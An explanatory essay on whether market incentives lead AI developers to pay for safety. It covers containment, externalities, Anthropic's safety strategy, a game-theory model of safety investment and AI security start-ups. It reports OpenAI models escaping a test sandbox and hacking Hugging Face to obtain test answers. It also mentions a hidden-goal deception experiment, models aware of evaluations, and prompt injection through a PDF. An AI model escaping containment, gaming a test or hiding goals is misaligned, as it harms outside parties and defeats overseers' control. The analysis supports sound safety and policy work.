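# Can companies profit from containing AI risk? Market incentives and the safety of AI developers

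## What containment means for a business, and when safety is worth its cost

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they largely decide how much to spend on keeping it safe. Safety work uses money, staff and computing power that could otherwise go into a more capable model or an earlier release. Economics and law matter as much as engineering in working out whether a profit-seeking company will spend enough on safety, and what would have to change if it will not.

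*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, proposes ten steps towards containing AI and synthetic biology. One is to align the incentives of the companies behind a technology with its containment, partly through new forms of company that combine profit with a social purpose. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, told Heuer (2024) in an interview in *AI and society* that this step is needed because companies respond to markets and shareholders, whose demands "may not always be the most compatible with containment". Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought most of the ten steps were largely unattainable because of bureaucracy and cost.

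### Containment and sandboxing

Suleyman uses the word "containment" broadly. A passage from the book, reprinted by its publisher in *From the Page* (2025), defines it as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. In another extract, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), Suleyman describes interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms, which he likens to guardrails rather than a "magic box" that seals a technology away. For a company, then, containment means keeping a powerful technology under meaningful human control by technical, commercial and legal means. These include testing a model before release, a contract that forbids certain uses, an insurance policy with safety conditions, or a decision not to sell. Containment is also a running cost. In his later essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist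 Superintelligence*, Suleyman argues that people would have to contain a self-improving AI constantly, not just once.

Engineers also use "containment" to mean sandboxing, which is running a model in an isolated computing environment that should keep it from reaching other systems. A sandbox is one tool of containment, and it can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave the test environment and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

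Legal means of containment were used only after the Hugging Face hack. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

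### The businesses involved

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most direct control over those models' safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called safety work "resource-intensive" when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. The company said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It described the returns on safety spending as unclear but said it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. It did not disclose how much it spent on safety in total, though it had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic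 also warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results.

Deployers are businesses that build a developer's model into their own products or operations. They gain when the model does useful work with little supervision and lose when it makes a costly mistake, but they often have no good way to inspect the model beforehand. Making AI useful inside a business takes heavy investment in customising the software and building guardrails around it, according to Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, so it has a commercial reason to offer AI that stays under human control without that extra work.

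Other companies earn money from the caution of developers and deployers. Sellers of safety services test, monitor, audit or certify AI systems for a fee, so their income depends on how worried their clients are or on what the law requires those clients to buy. Insurers collect premiums and profit when the companies they insure have fewer accidents, but they could face a loss too large to absorb. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

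Investors share in a developer's growth and can ordinarily lose no more than they put in. Some may value a company less if it has a duty to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, a possibility that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised about Anthropic. Investors can leave the worst outcomes out of their calculations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and observed that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

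### When a safeguard pays

A firm that cares only about profit buys a safeguard when its own expected saving exceeds the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard reduces society's expected loss by $500 million a year, from $1 billion to $500 million.

Now suppose the developer would bear only 10% of the loss, through damages, fines and lost sales, while people with no connection to the company would bear the rest. The developer would expect to save $50 million a year from a safeguard that costs $100 million, so it declines, and society forgoes a net gain of $400 million a year. The developer buys the safeguard only if it bears at least 20% of the loss, because its share of the $500 million expected saving then covers the cost.

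Let *C* be the cost of the safeguard, *L* the size of the loss, *p₀* and *p₁* the chance of the accident without and with the safeguard, and *s* the share of the loss that the firm bears. The safeguard is worth its cost to society when (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* is greater than *C*. It is worth its cost to the firm when *s* × (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Cheap safeguards can pass the firm's test even when *s* is small. If the safeguard in the example cost $10 million, it would be worth buying for a developer that bore just over 2% of the loss. The gap between private and social value matters most for expensive precautions against large accidents.

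Economists call the 90% that falls on outsiders an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes as its baseline an idealised case in which courts make firms pay for all the harm they cause. Each firm then adds precautions until the last dollar spent on them prevents one dollar of harm. Real firms often bear less than the full loss. Some are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for the harm they might cause. In other cases, the victim cannot prove fault or does not sue. Hugging Face would have had to show that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent, which Weil thought might be quite difficult. Its chief executive said at the end of July that it would not take legal action for the time being (Khaleej Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*,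 2026).

Safety can bring in business as well as prevent losses. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand. In the example, a developer that bore 10% of the loss would break even if the safeguard also earned it $50 million a year from cautious customers.

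But making a model safer can require a developer to give up performance, time or money, a loss that AI researchers call the alignment tax. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, describes several examples. Testing and research take money, and delay may let a competitor reach the market first. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful, and a company that refuses on principle to build some kinds of facial recognition loses the revenue. Suppose the $100 million safeguard also delayed a release and cost the developer $150 million in lost profit. The developer would then have to bear half of the accident's cost for the safeguard to pay for itself. The safeguard's cost to society might hardly change, because much of the lost profit would go to a competitor.

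All of this assumes that the developer knows the odds of an accident. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks, the software behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, so a company may be too confident in its own system and spend too little on making it safe. A developer that believed the safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1% would estimate the total saving at $50 million, and would reject the safeguard even if the developer had to bear the entire loss. Measuring the risk better may be difficult. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's admission that models may be aware of its evaluations, which limits the company's ability to assess their safety.

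### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

How much of a loss comes back to the company depends to a large extent on who gets hurt. Customer harm is an accident that hurts the people who bought or use the product. Third-party harm hurts people who never did either. One defect can cause both: Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the people in the car. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insurance, sorts accidents by victim and by size, with these examples from AI:

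| | Customer harm | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A coding agent bought from another firm puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

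The attack on Hugging Face resembled the last of these examples in that the models were still being tested and the victim had no part in the test.

Markets penalize sellers for harming customers by lowering the price they can charge. A buyer who expects a product to cause $100 of harm will pay about $100 less for it than for a harmless one, so the seller bears the cost even before any court is involved. Buyers can also leave after an accident and warn others. Trout notes that two scholars of law and economics, Polinsky and Shavell, even claim that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability for product accidents. But this mechanism depends on buyers knowing how safe the product is, and Askell and colleagues argue that customers can no more judge a complex AI model by looking at it than they can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure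 could be catastrophic. Trout adds that reputation can make up for some of this missing information, but less well as competition increases.

People who are harmed by a product but don't buy it can't pressure the company by refusing to buy or by bargaining over the price. If customers are content with the product, harm to outsiders affects the company only through the courts, regulators or a public outcry.

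*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015), a study of British financial firms, gives some idea of how large the difference can be. It measured how share prices moved when regulators announced that they had punished a listed company. British regulators at the time normally published nothing until a case was closed, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. Of the 341 announcements between 2001 and January 2011, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers dropped cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other events could have moved the price, which left 40.

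On average, the market value that firms lost through damage to their reputation was nearly nine times the fine. But this loss appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Share prices did not react when it had hurt outsiders, as in money laundering. Armour and colleagues' explanation is that people who trade with a firm change their terms when they learn it has cheated people like them, but have no such reason to do so when the victims are outsiders. In a VoxEU column, the three conclude that penalties should be much greater for misconduct that hurts outsiders.

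The sample is small and concerns financial misconduct, whereas an AI accident may involve no wrongdoing. Still, the result agrees with most earlier research, including American studies of other kinds of corporate misconduct. The study also found that bigger firms suffered smaller reputational losses, which is discouraging for anyone who would rely on reputation to discipline the largest AI companies.

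A very large accident would make the distinction between customers and third parties less clear, because some of the victims would be customers too. It could also damage companies that had nothing to do with it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. That risk gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because the company that causes the accident bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

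### Five views of the problem

People disagree about what to do largely because they disagree about which part of this calculation can be changed. Amodei and others at Anthropic hold that safety is profitable because customers will choose models they can control and trust. Askell and colleagues warn that competition can undermine safety, since a developer that takes extra time may lose its place to one that does not. Weil would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Suleyman and others think companies must be built differently, with purposes that can outweigh profit when the two conflict. Others want rules that bind every developer, so that none gains by leaving out a safeguard. Anthropic leans the same way on slowing frontier development. By thezvi's reading of its filing, it will not take most of the steps unless the rest of the industry does.

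## The view that safety pays the developer

Anthropic's founders describe their strategy as a "race to the top", meaning competition that pushes safety standards up instead of down. The critical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* summarizes the plan as showing that a company can lead in AI while prioritizing safety, and making safety a selling point so that other developers have to improve too. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the reasoning is that a developer that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise developers that care less will set the standard there. Once there, it could publish its methods, hire the best alignment researchers and speak to governments with some authority. Rivals would see that its practices work and copy them.

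The plan depends on money, because a careful developer that could not earn enough to train frontier models would lose its influence over the others. Dario Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the founders had no idea at first how the company would make money, but later found what he calls "synergies" between safety research and the models that businesses wanted to buy. Earlier, while at OpenAI, he had worried that rapid scaling, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*.

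His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the same case to an audience at Stanford. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. Some investors agree. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, compares AI with aviation. He writes that about five billion passengers a year board aircraft without worrying because decades of careful work made flying safe, and that AI will need the same kind of trust to spread. But he thinks that existential threats from misaligned systems, among other dangers, are unlikely to be solved by profit alone and will need public investment and international cooperation.

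All of these people stand to gain if others believe them. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion after the company listed its shares in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Ralston runs a fund that invests in companies selling AI safety tools. Their word is therefore weak evidence, though they may still be right. A better way to judge the case is to examine each way safety might earn or save a developer money.

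### Models that do what people ask

A model that people can control is also a more useful product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model trained only to predict text continues whatever passage it receives, which is often not what the user wants. To correct this, a developer hires workers to judge the model's answers and trains a second model to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method grew out of alignment research, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. It made models less likely to produce toxic text. It also made them follow instructions, which is much of what customers now pay for.

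In this case a safety technique improved the product, so a developer interested only in profit would have adopted it. Other safety research has taken far longer to earn anything. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, had no commercial value for roughly the first four years Anthropic worked on it. Anthropic paid for a team throughout that period and published the results for competitors to use. A company interested only in profit would have had good reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

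Training on human feedback also rewards only what the human judges can see. In 2023 Vox described an experiment at Anthropic meant to explore this weakness. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was building a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Co-founder Jared Kaplan thought it might, because simple deception could be inefficient enough for training to eliminate. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the researchers might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

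The commercial reward also depends only on behaviour that customers see. A customer who gets good answers will pay the same price whether the model is trustworthy or only behaves well in the situations that customer has seen. Developers therefore have a strong business reason to fix bad behaviour that users notice, but a much weaker one to look for problems that have not yet shown up in use.

### Buyers who want reliability

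Amodei argues that a developer's choice of customers changes its incentives. He told Kahn that a company that serves consumers tends to end up selling their attention to advertisers, which gives it a reason to make its products addictive. A business customer pays for the model's work and loses money when the model invents a fact or ignores an instruction. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked.

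Reliability of this kind mainly prevents harm to customers, but the same safeguard can sometimes protect outsiders too. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, to screen prompts for attempts to get around Claude's restrictions and to check Claude's answers. Kahn lists instructions for making a bioweapon, company secrets and hate speech among the outputs that such guardrails should prevent. A bank might buy the product to protect its secrets. If the same defences also make it harder to extract weapons instructions, the public gets some protection that the bank has paid for.

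This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it explains how a market could reduce third-party harm even if no one in it cares about third parties. It works best when the safeguard is cheap. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic expected to be able to block a very narrow range of dangerous tasks, such as help with biological weapons, without making its models less commercially viable.

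A customer who wants a reliable model usually also wants it soon, and has little reason to pay for months of tests on dangers to other people. Daniela Amodei acknowledged at Stanford that a new tension over the pace of deployment had emerged as models became more capable, The Stanford Daily reported. She also cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its most capable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Legal experts told NPR that stock market pressure could make such delays harder to choose.

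It is also hard to tell how much of a developer's success comes from safety. Kahn reports that clients in finance and health care pushed the software company Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure, but that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better than its rivals.

### Accidents that cost money and trust

A developer can also profit from safety by avoiding losses. When models prove unreliable, customers complain and the company hurries to respond. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some of them that day. If one developer fixes a flaw that several models share, its competitors face pressure to do the same. This can improve products quickly, provided users notice the flaw and the first failures do little damage.

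Lawsuits can also make harm to outsiders expensive for a developer. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over its use of pirated libraries of books. The authors could sue whether or not they were Anthropic's customers. Kahn writes that the company might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. CBS News reports that Anthropic has since told investors it could be sued over harm that its models cause.

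The authors who sued Anthropic had some advantages that victims of an AI accident may lack. They could identify the books it had copied, rely on established copyright law and sue together. Someone harmed by a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used. The settlement also concerned Anthropic's decision about its training data, whereas a developer may not foresee how a model will misbehave. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer more reason to prevent harms that victims can trace to it than harms they cannot.

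### Staff who prefer a careful employer

Few people can do frontier AI research, and some of them will not work for a company they consider reckless. Anthropic began this way. Amodei said that he and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought its leaders were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. According to Vox, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions. OpenAI therefore lost experienced researchers and gained a competitor, which by 2025 had overtaken it in revenue from businesses that build on the two companies' models.

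Such a loss should discourage any developer from neglecting safety. But the effect is hard to separate from the effects of pay and prestige. NPR reports that Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion in company shares after the listing. Those shares give them a strong reason to stay, whatever they think of the company's safety work. A developer's reputation for care can also fade. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

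Departures can also make a careless developer more careless. The people most likely to resign over safety are those who would have argued for caution if they had stayed. Their employer suffers a commercial loss, but it also faces less internal opposition the next time it decides whether to release a model.

### Practices that rivals copy

The channels described so far explain why one developer might take care, but the race to the top also requires its competitors to follow. Anthropic's main example is its responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to adopt stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The policy sorts models into levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a level 2 model poses risks comparable to those of other technologies. A level 3 model, he said, could enable an unskilled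 person to do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that now take the equivalent of a doctorate in virology. He estimated that without safeguards such a model could raise the number of people capable of this from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Before releasing it, Anthropic would have to train it to refuse requests for such help and protect it more strongly against theft.

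Once one developer publishes a policy, employees, customers and journalists can ask why another has no equivalent. Amodei said that the other companies all followed Anthropic within a few months, but *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

The essay's larger objection, which it calls the adoption problem, is that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. If five developers copy a good practice and a sixth ignores it, the sixth can still cause a catastrophe. The essay proposes combining the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", a minimum standard that every developer has to meet. It also notes that Anthropic does not seem to have claimed that a race to the top would be enough. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures.

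Copying also weakens the commercial reason to go first. A safety practice that only one developer follows can attract customers, but it loses that advantage once all developers follow it. A company that wanted only profit would therefore prefer to keep its best methods secret, which would slow or stop the race to the top. The strategy needs a leader with some motive besides profit, such as wanting the whole industry to be safer.

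Asked how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was just marketing, Amodei mentioned its interpretability research, which earned nothing for years. He also said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". These are good examples of a company accepting a cost for safety, so they do not show that safety pays. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear such costs in its prospectus, which was written for investors.

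Standards can also loosen. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Competitors that had followed Anthropic in adopting a strict rule could cite this change when relaxing their own.

### A model of safety investment

Much of this argument rests on anecdotes and on statements by interested parties. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out what companies would do if they cared only about profit. In its model, one provider trains a large language model and sells access to several competing deployers. In one example, the deployers are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves each agency money but occasionally gives a customer unqualified legal advice about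 cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

The companies act in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

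In this economic model, companies invest in safety by collecting data and training on it. More data makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the one before. The provider's data benefits every deployer, though less than data that a deployer collects for its own task. In the main version of the model, only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The provider gains from safety indirectly, because deployers will pay a higher fee for an AI system that causes fewer accidents.

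Each deployer keeps investing until one more example would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. That gives a target level of safety:

*kₘ* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *kₘ* is the amount of safety data that the deployer wants its version of the model to have in total. It is measured in examples as useful as the deployer's own. The deployer buys whatever the provider has not already supplied.
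- *b* is the accident penalty: how much accidents add to the cost of each unit the deployer produces when the model has had no additional safety training.
- *A* is the profit that the deployer loses for each dollar added to its cost per unit. It depends on the size of the market, the number of competitors and how similar their products are.
- *λ* is the cost of collecting one example and training on it.
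- *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows. When *β* is 1, twice as much data means half as many accidents.

Suppose that *β* is 1, that each example costs $10, and that accidents would cost a deployer $10 million in profit if nobody did any safety training (*b* multiplied by *A*). The target is then the square root of 1,000,000, or 1,000 examples, which cost $10,000 and reduce the loss from accidents to $10,000. If the penalty becomes four times as large, the target doubles to 2,000 examples and the number of accidents halves. Accidents fall less when data is less effective at preventing them. With *β* at 0.5, a fourfold penalty increases investment about two and a half times but reduces accidents by only 37%.

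#### Why deployers invest more than their industry would like

Tsoy finds that competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from the other agencies. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because another agency has lost it. Each agency therefore has a reason to spend more on safety than the agencies would choose together.

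Tsoy measures the similarity of the deployers' products on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five deployers, a similarity of 0.5 and *β* at 1, his formulas imply that each deployer invests about 53% more than would maximise their joint profit.

That does not mean that deployers spend too much from the public's point of view. In the same example, they invest about 3% less than the amount that would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit to consumers. Market welfare leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although an appendix to the paper considers it.

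Competition does not always increase safety, either. Adding deployers lowers each one's profit and the safety target it sets. The five deployers in the example invest more than a cartel of five would, but less than two competitors would in the same market.

#### Why the provider may invest too little

If the provider makes its model safer, every deployer saves money on its own training, but the provider has to bargain for a share of that saving. Let *φ* be the provider's bargaining power, measured as the share of the gain it obtains, and let *ρ* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well its data transfers to the deployers' tasks. If the provider charges a subscription and the deployers also invest, the provider invests a fraction *φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*)) of the amount that would be best for the industry. When *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, the provider gets half of the gain but invests only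 0.5 squared, or one quarter, of that amount.

The effect on safety is less alarming than that figure suggests, because the deployers supply the safety that the provider does not. Suppose ten deployers each want 20 units of safety, and data costs the same for everyone. The provider's investment includes one unit for the model's safety before any additional training.

| | Provider maximises its own profit | Best for the industry |
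|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 6.25 | 25 |
| What this is worth to each deployer | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each deployer's own investment | 17.5 | 15 |
| Total safety of each deployer's version | 20 | 20 |
| Data that the whole industry pays for | 180.25 | 174 |

Every version of the model is equally safe in both cases, but the industry spends more when the provider does too little, because ten deployers separately buy protection that the provider could have supplied more cheaply. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee alone. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

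How the provider charges also affects how much it invests. A fee for each token, the small unit of text that language models process, raises a deployer's costs every time it uses the model, so the deployer produces less and there is less profit to share. With five deployers and the same similarity as before, the provider would invest only about 18% of the best amount, instead of 25%.

If there are enough deployers, the provider may invest so much in safety that the deployers stop investing. The provider alone then determines how safe the model is, and if it invests too little, there will be more accidents. But underinvestment is less certain in this case, because competition makes deployers value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and they pay the provider accordingly.

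#### How far the model supports the argument

Tsoy's results strengthen the case that safety pays by showing that a developer can have a financial reason to make its model safer even if nobody blames or sues it for an accident. Its customers suffer the losses, so they pay more for a model that prevents them.

Supporters of the race to the top expect the frontier developer to lead on safety, but in Tsoy's calculations it may do less than its share while the customers who deploy its models make up the difference. Those customers can do that for a chatbot that gives bad advice about bookings, but they could not have done it for the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because those models were still being tested.

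Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. He also assumes that the deployers are alike, that no company can use AI to drive its competitors out of the market, and that more safety training never makes a model less useful. The last assumption removes most of the alignment tax. The deployers in the model also know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. Real deployers often cannot judge this, and they would not pay the provider to invest without knowing it.

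The main version assumes that the provider is not directly liable for accidents, but an appendix covers the case where it is. Moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider only raises the fee, to cover the provider's new costs. Adding liability that nobody bore before increases investment, as long as more safety data can prevent most of the accidents it covers. This second case is the important one for harm to outsiders, because harm that nobody has to pay for is not included in *b* and doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

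Another appendix allows for several providers. If deployers cannot easily switch between them, competition lowers the providers' fees but does not change their investment in safety. This result offers limited reassurance because developers do not compete only on price. The model does not reward a provider for releasing its product first, and people who expect competition to reduce safety are worried about the pressure to do so.

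## Companies that sell AI safety to others

A company can also make money from AI risk by selling protection to others. In Tsoy's model, deployers do their own safety training when the developer supplies too little. Many real deployers lack the staff for this work, and a growing number of firms offer to do parts of it.

### What these companies sell

Testing firms try to misuse a model or break its defences, a practice called red-teaming, so that the customer can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether a model could help an attacker and how well the model resists attacks. The company says it works with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

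Monitoring and security firms sell mainly to deployers. Some of their software controls which AI tools employees use and what data they enter. Other products monitor AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending an email or changing a database, and block actions that break the customer's rules. Assurance firms test, audit or certify AI systems so that customers or regulators can rely on them without examining the systems themselves.

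### From a worry to a product

Suppose a large company uses an AI agent to handle paperwork. The agent opens files from strangers and can access the company's internal systems. The company's security staff worry about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in a document and the model follows it as if it came from the company.

Rein Security, a start-up based in New York and Tel Aviv, sells software for this problem. The software runs alongside the agent, shows security staff each line of code the agent runs and each resource it opens, and blocks harmful actions. The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* describes a case in which a global company's agent opened a PDF with a hidden instruction to act outside its role, and Rein's software detected and stopped the action.

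Most of the evidence buyers see comes from the seller. Rein Security, for example, says it protects thousands of agents and names the insurer Lemonade among its customers. Market Business News' *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents* cautions that these are the company's own claims, not an independent assessment of how many incidents the product prevents. Rein also says its revenue has grown eightfold since its launch in January 2026, but has not disclosed the amount.

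Rein's researchers have also shown how they compromised the AI shopping agent of one of the five largest American retailers. Buyers can learn from such a demonstration that an unprotected agent is in danger, but not how much safer Rein's product would make it, which they need to know to decide whether the product is worth its price. The product's records don't show this either, because they list only the attacks that the software caught.

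Some useful precautions require no new product. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. Monitoring can help, but it doesn't replace those limits.

### The size of the business

The market for securing AI is small but growing quickly. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects worldwide spending on securing AI to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) puts total AI spending in 2026 at $2.59 trillion. If both forecasts are right, buyers will spend about 11 cents on securing AI for every $100 they spend on AI that year.

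Investors expect the market to grow. Irregular announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says the company already had "millions in annual revenue". WitnessAI, a Californian firm that monitors AI agents, raised $58 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026). The company said its recurring revenue had grown more than 500% in a year.

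Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million, CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea for $260 million and Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence for an estimated $500 million. A larger owner can offer a safety tool to thousands of existing customers, but it may also steer the start-up towards what those customers already want.

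Assurance is harder to measure. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent firms that check other companies' systems made up a relatively small part of the market. The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that it would reach £6.53 billion by then if growth continues at its recent pace.

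### The case for safety start-ups

Supporters of these companies often compare them with cybersecurity firms, which grew as breaches became more expensive. Ralston argues that cybersecurity made the internet economy possible, because companies could build online businesses only when customers and partners trusted their systems. He values the industry at $300 billion; Gartner (2025) put 2025 spending on information security at $213 billion. His fund has invested in Lucid Computing, which verifies where in the world an AI model is running; Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against attacks; and an insurance start-up.

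Other supporters argue that selling a product is a good way to spread safety research. An executive who has never read a paper on alignment can still decide whether a monitoring tool is worth its price. Sales also give quick feedback, whereas a research group funded by grants can work for years on something nobody uses. Venture capitalists have far more money to invest than the few donors who support AI safety.

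Supporters also point out that companies other than the developer can stop an accident. When someone pays by card, the shop's payment processor, the card network and the bank can all check for fraud. A request to an AI model may likewise pass through several companies' software before it has any effect, and each company could add a check.

Sceptics argue that a start-up has to follow its customers, who may want something different from what its founders set out to build. The founders can justify each small change of direction as necessary for survival and end up running an ordinary software company. Supporters answer that research groups also drift towards whatever pleases their donors. Even if they do, a start-up's customers may still need different things from the public.

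The comparison with cybersecurity is most convincing when the company buying protection would itself suffer the loss. A company with careless security can lose data, days of work and its customers' trust, so it has good reason to pay for protection. Breaches are also common enough for companies to learn what they cost. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, and none has happened for companies to learn from.

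### Which risks have buyers

Gartner's forecast covers tools that protect AI applications, control how employees use AI, manage the traffic between a business and its models, and help the business follow its own rules and the law. All of these chiefly protect the organisation that buys them.

| Risk | Who would bear most of the loss | Who pays for protection |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool leaks confidential data | The company using the tool, and its customers | The company using the tool |
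| An agent makes a costly mistake or obeys an attacker | The company using the agent | The company using the agent |
| An AI system fails a legal or contractual check | The company that needs to pass | The company that needs to pass |
| A model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack | The public | Developers, governments and donors |
| A model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it | The public | Developers, governments and donors |

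Outside experts do study the last two risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that assessors with access to developers' private information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. But most of the private groups that do this work are non-profits, funded by developers' payments and by donations. These groups and government institutes together probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

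Irregular is a partial exception, because it makes money by testing AI models for dangerous hacking skills. Its customers include frontier developers, whose reasons for paying include protecting their reputations and following their own published safety policies.

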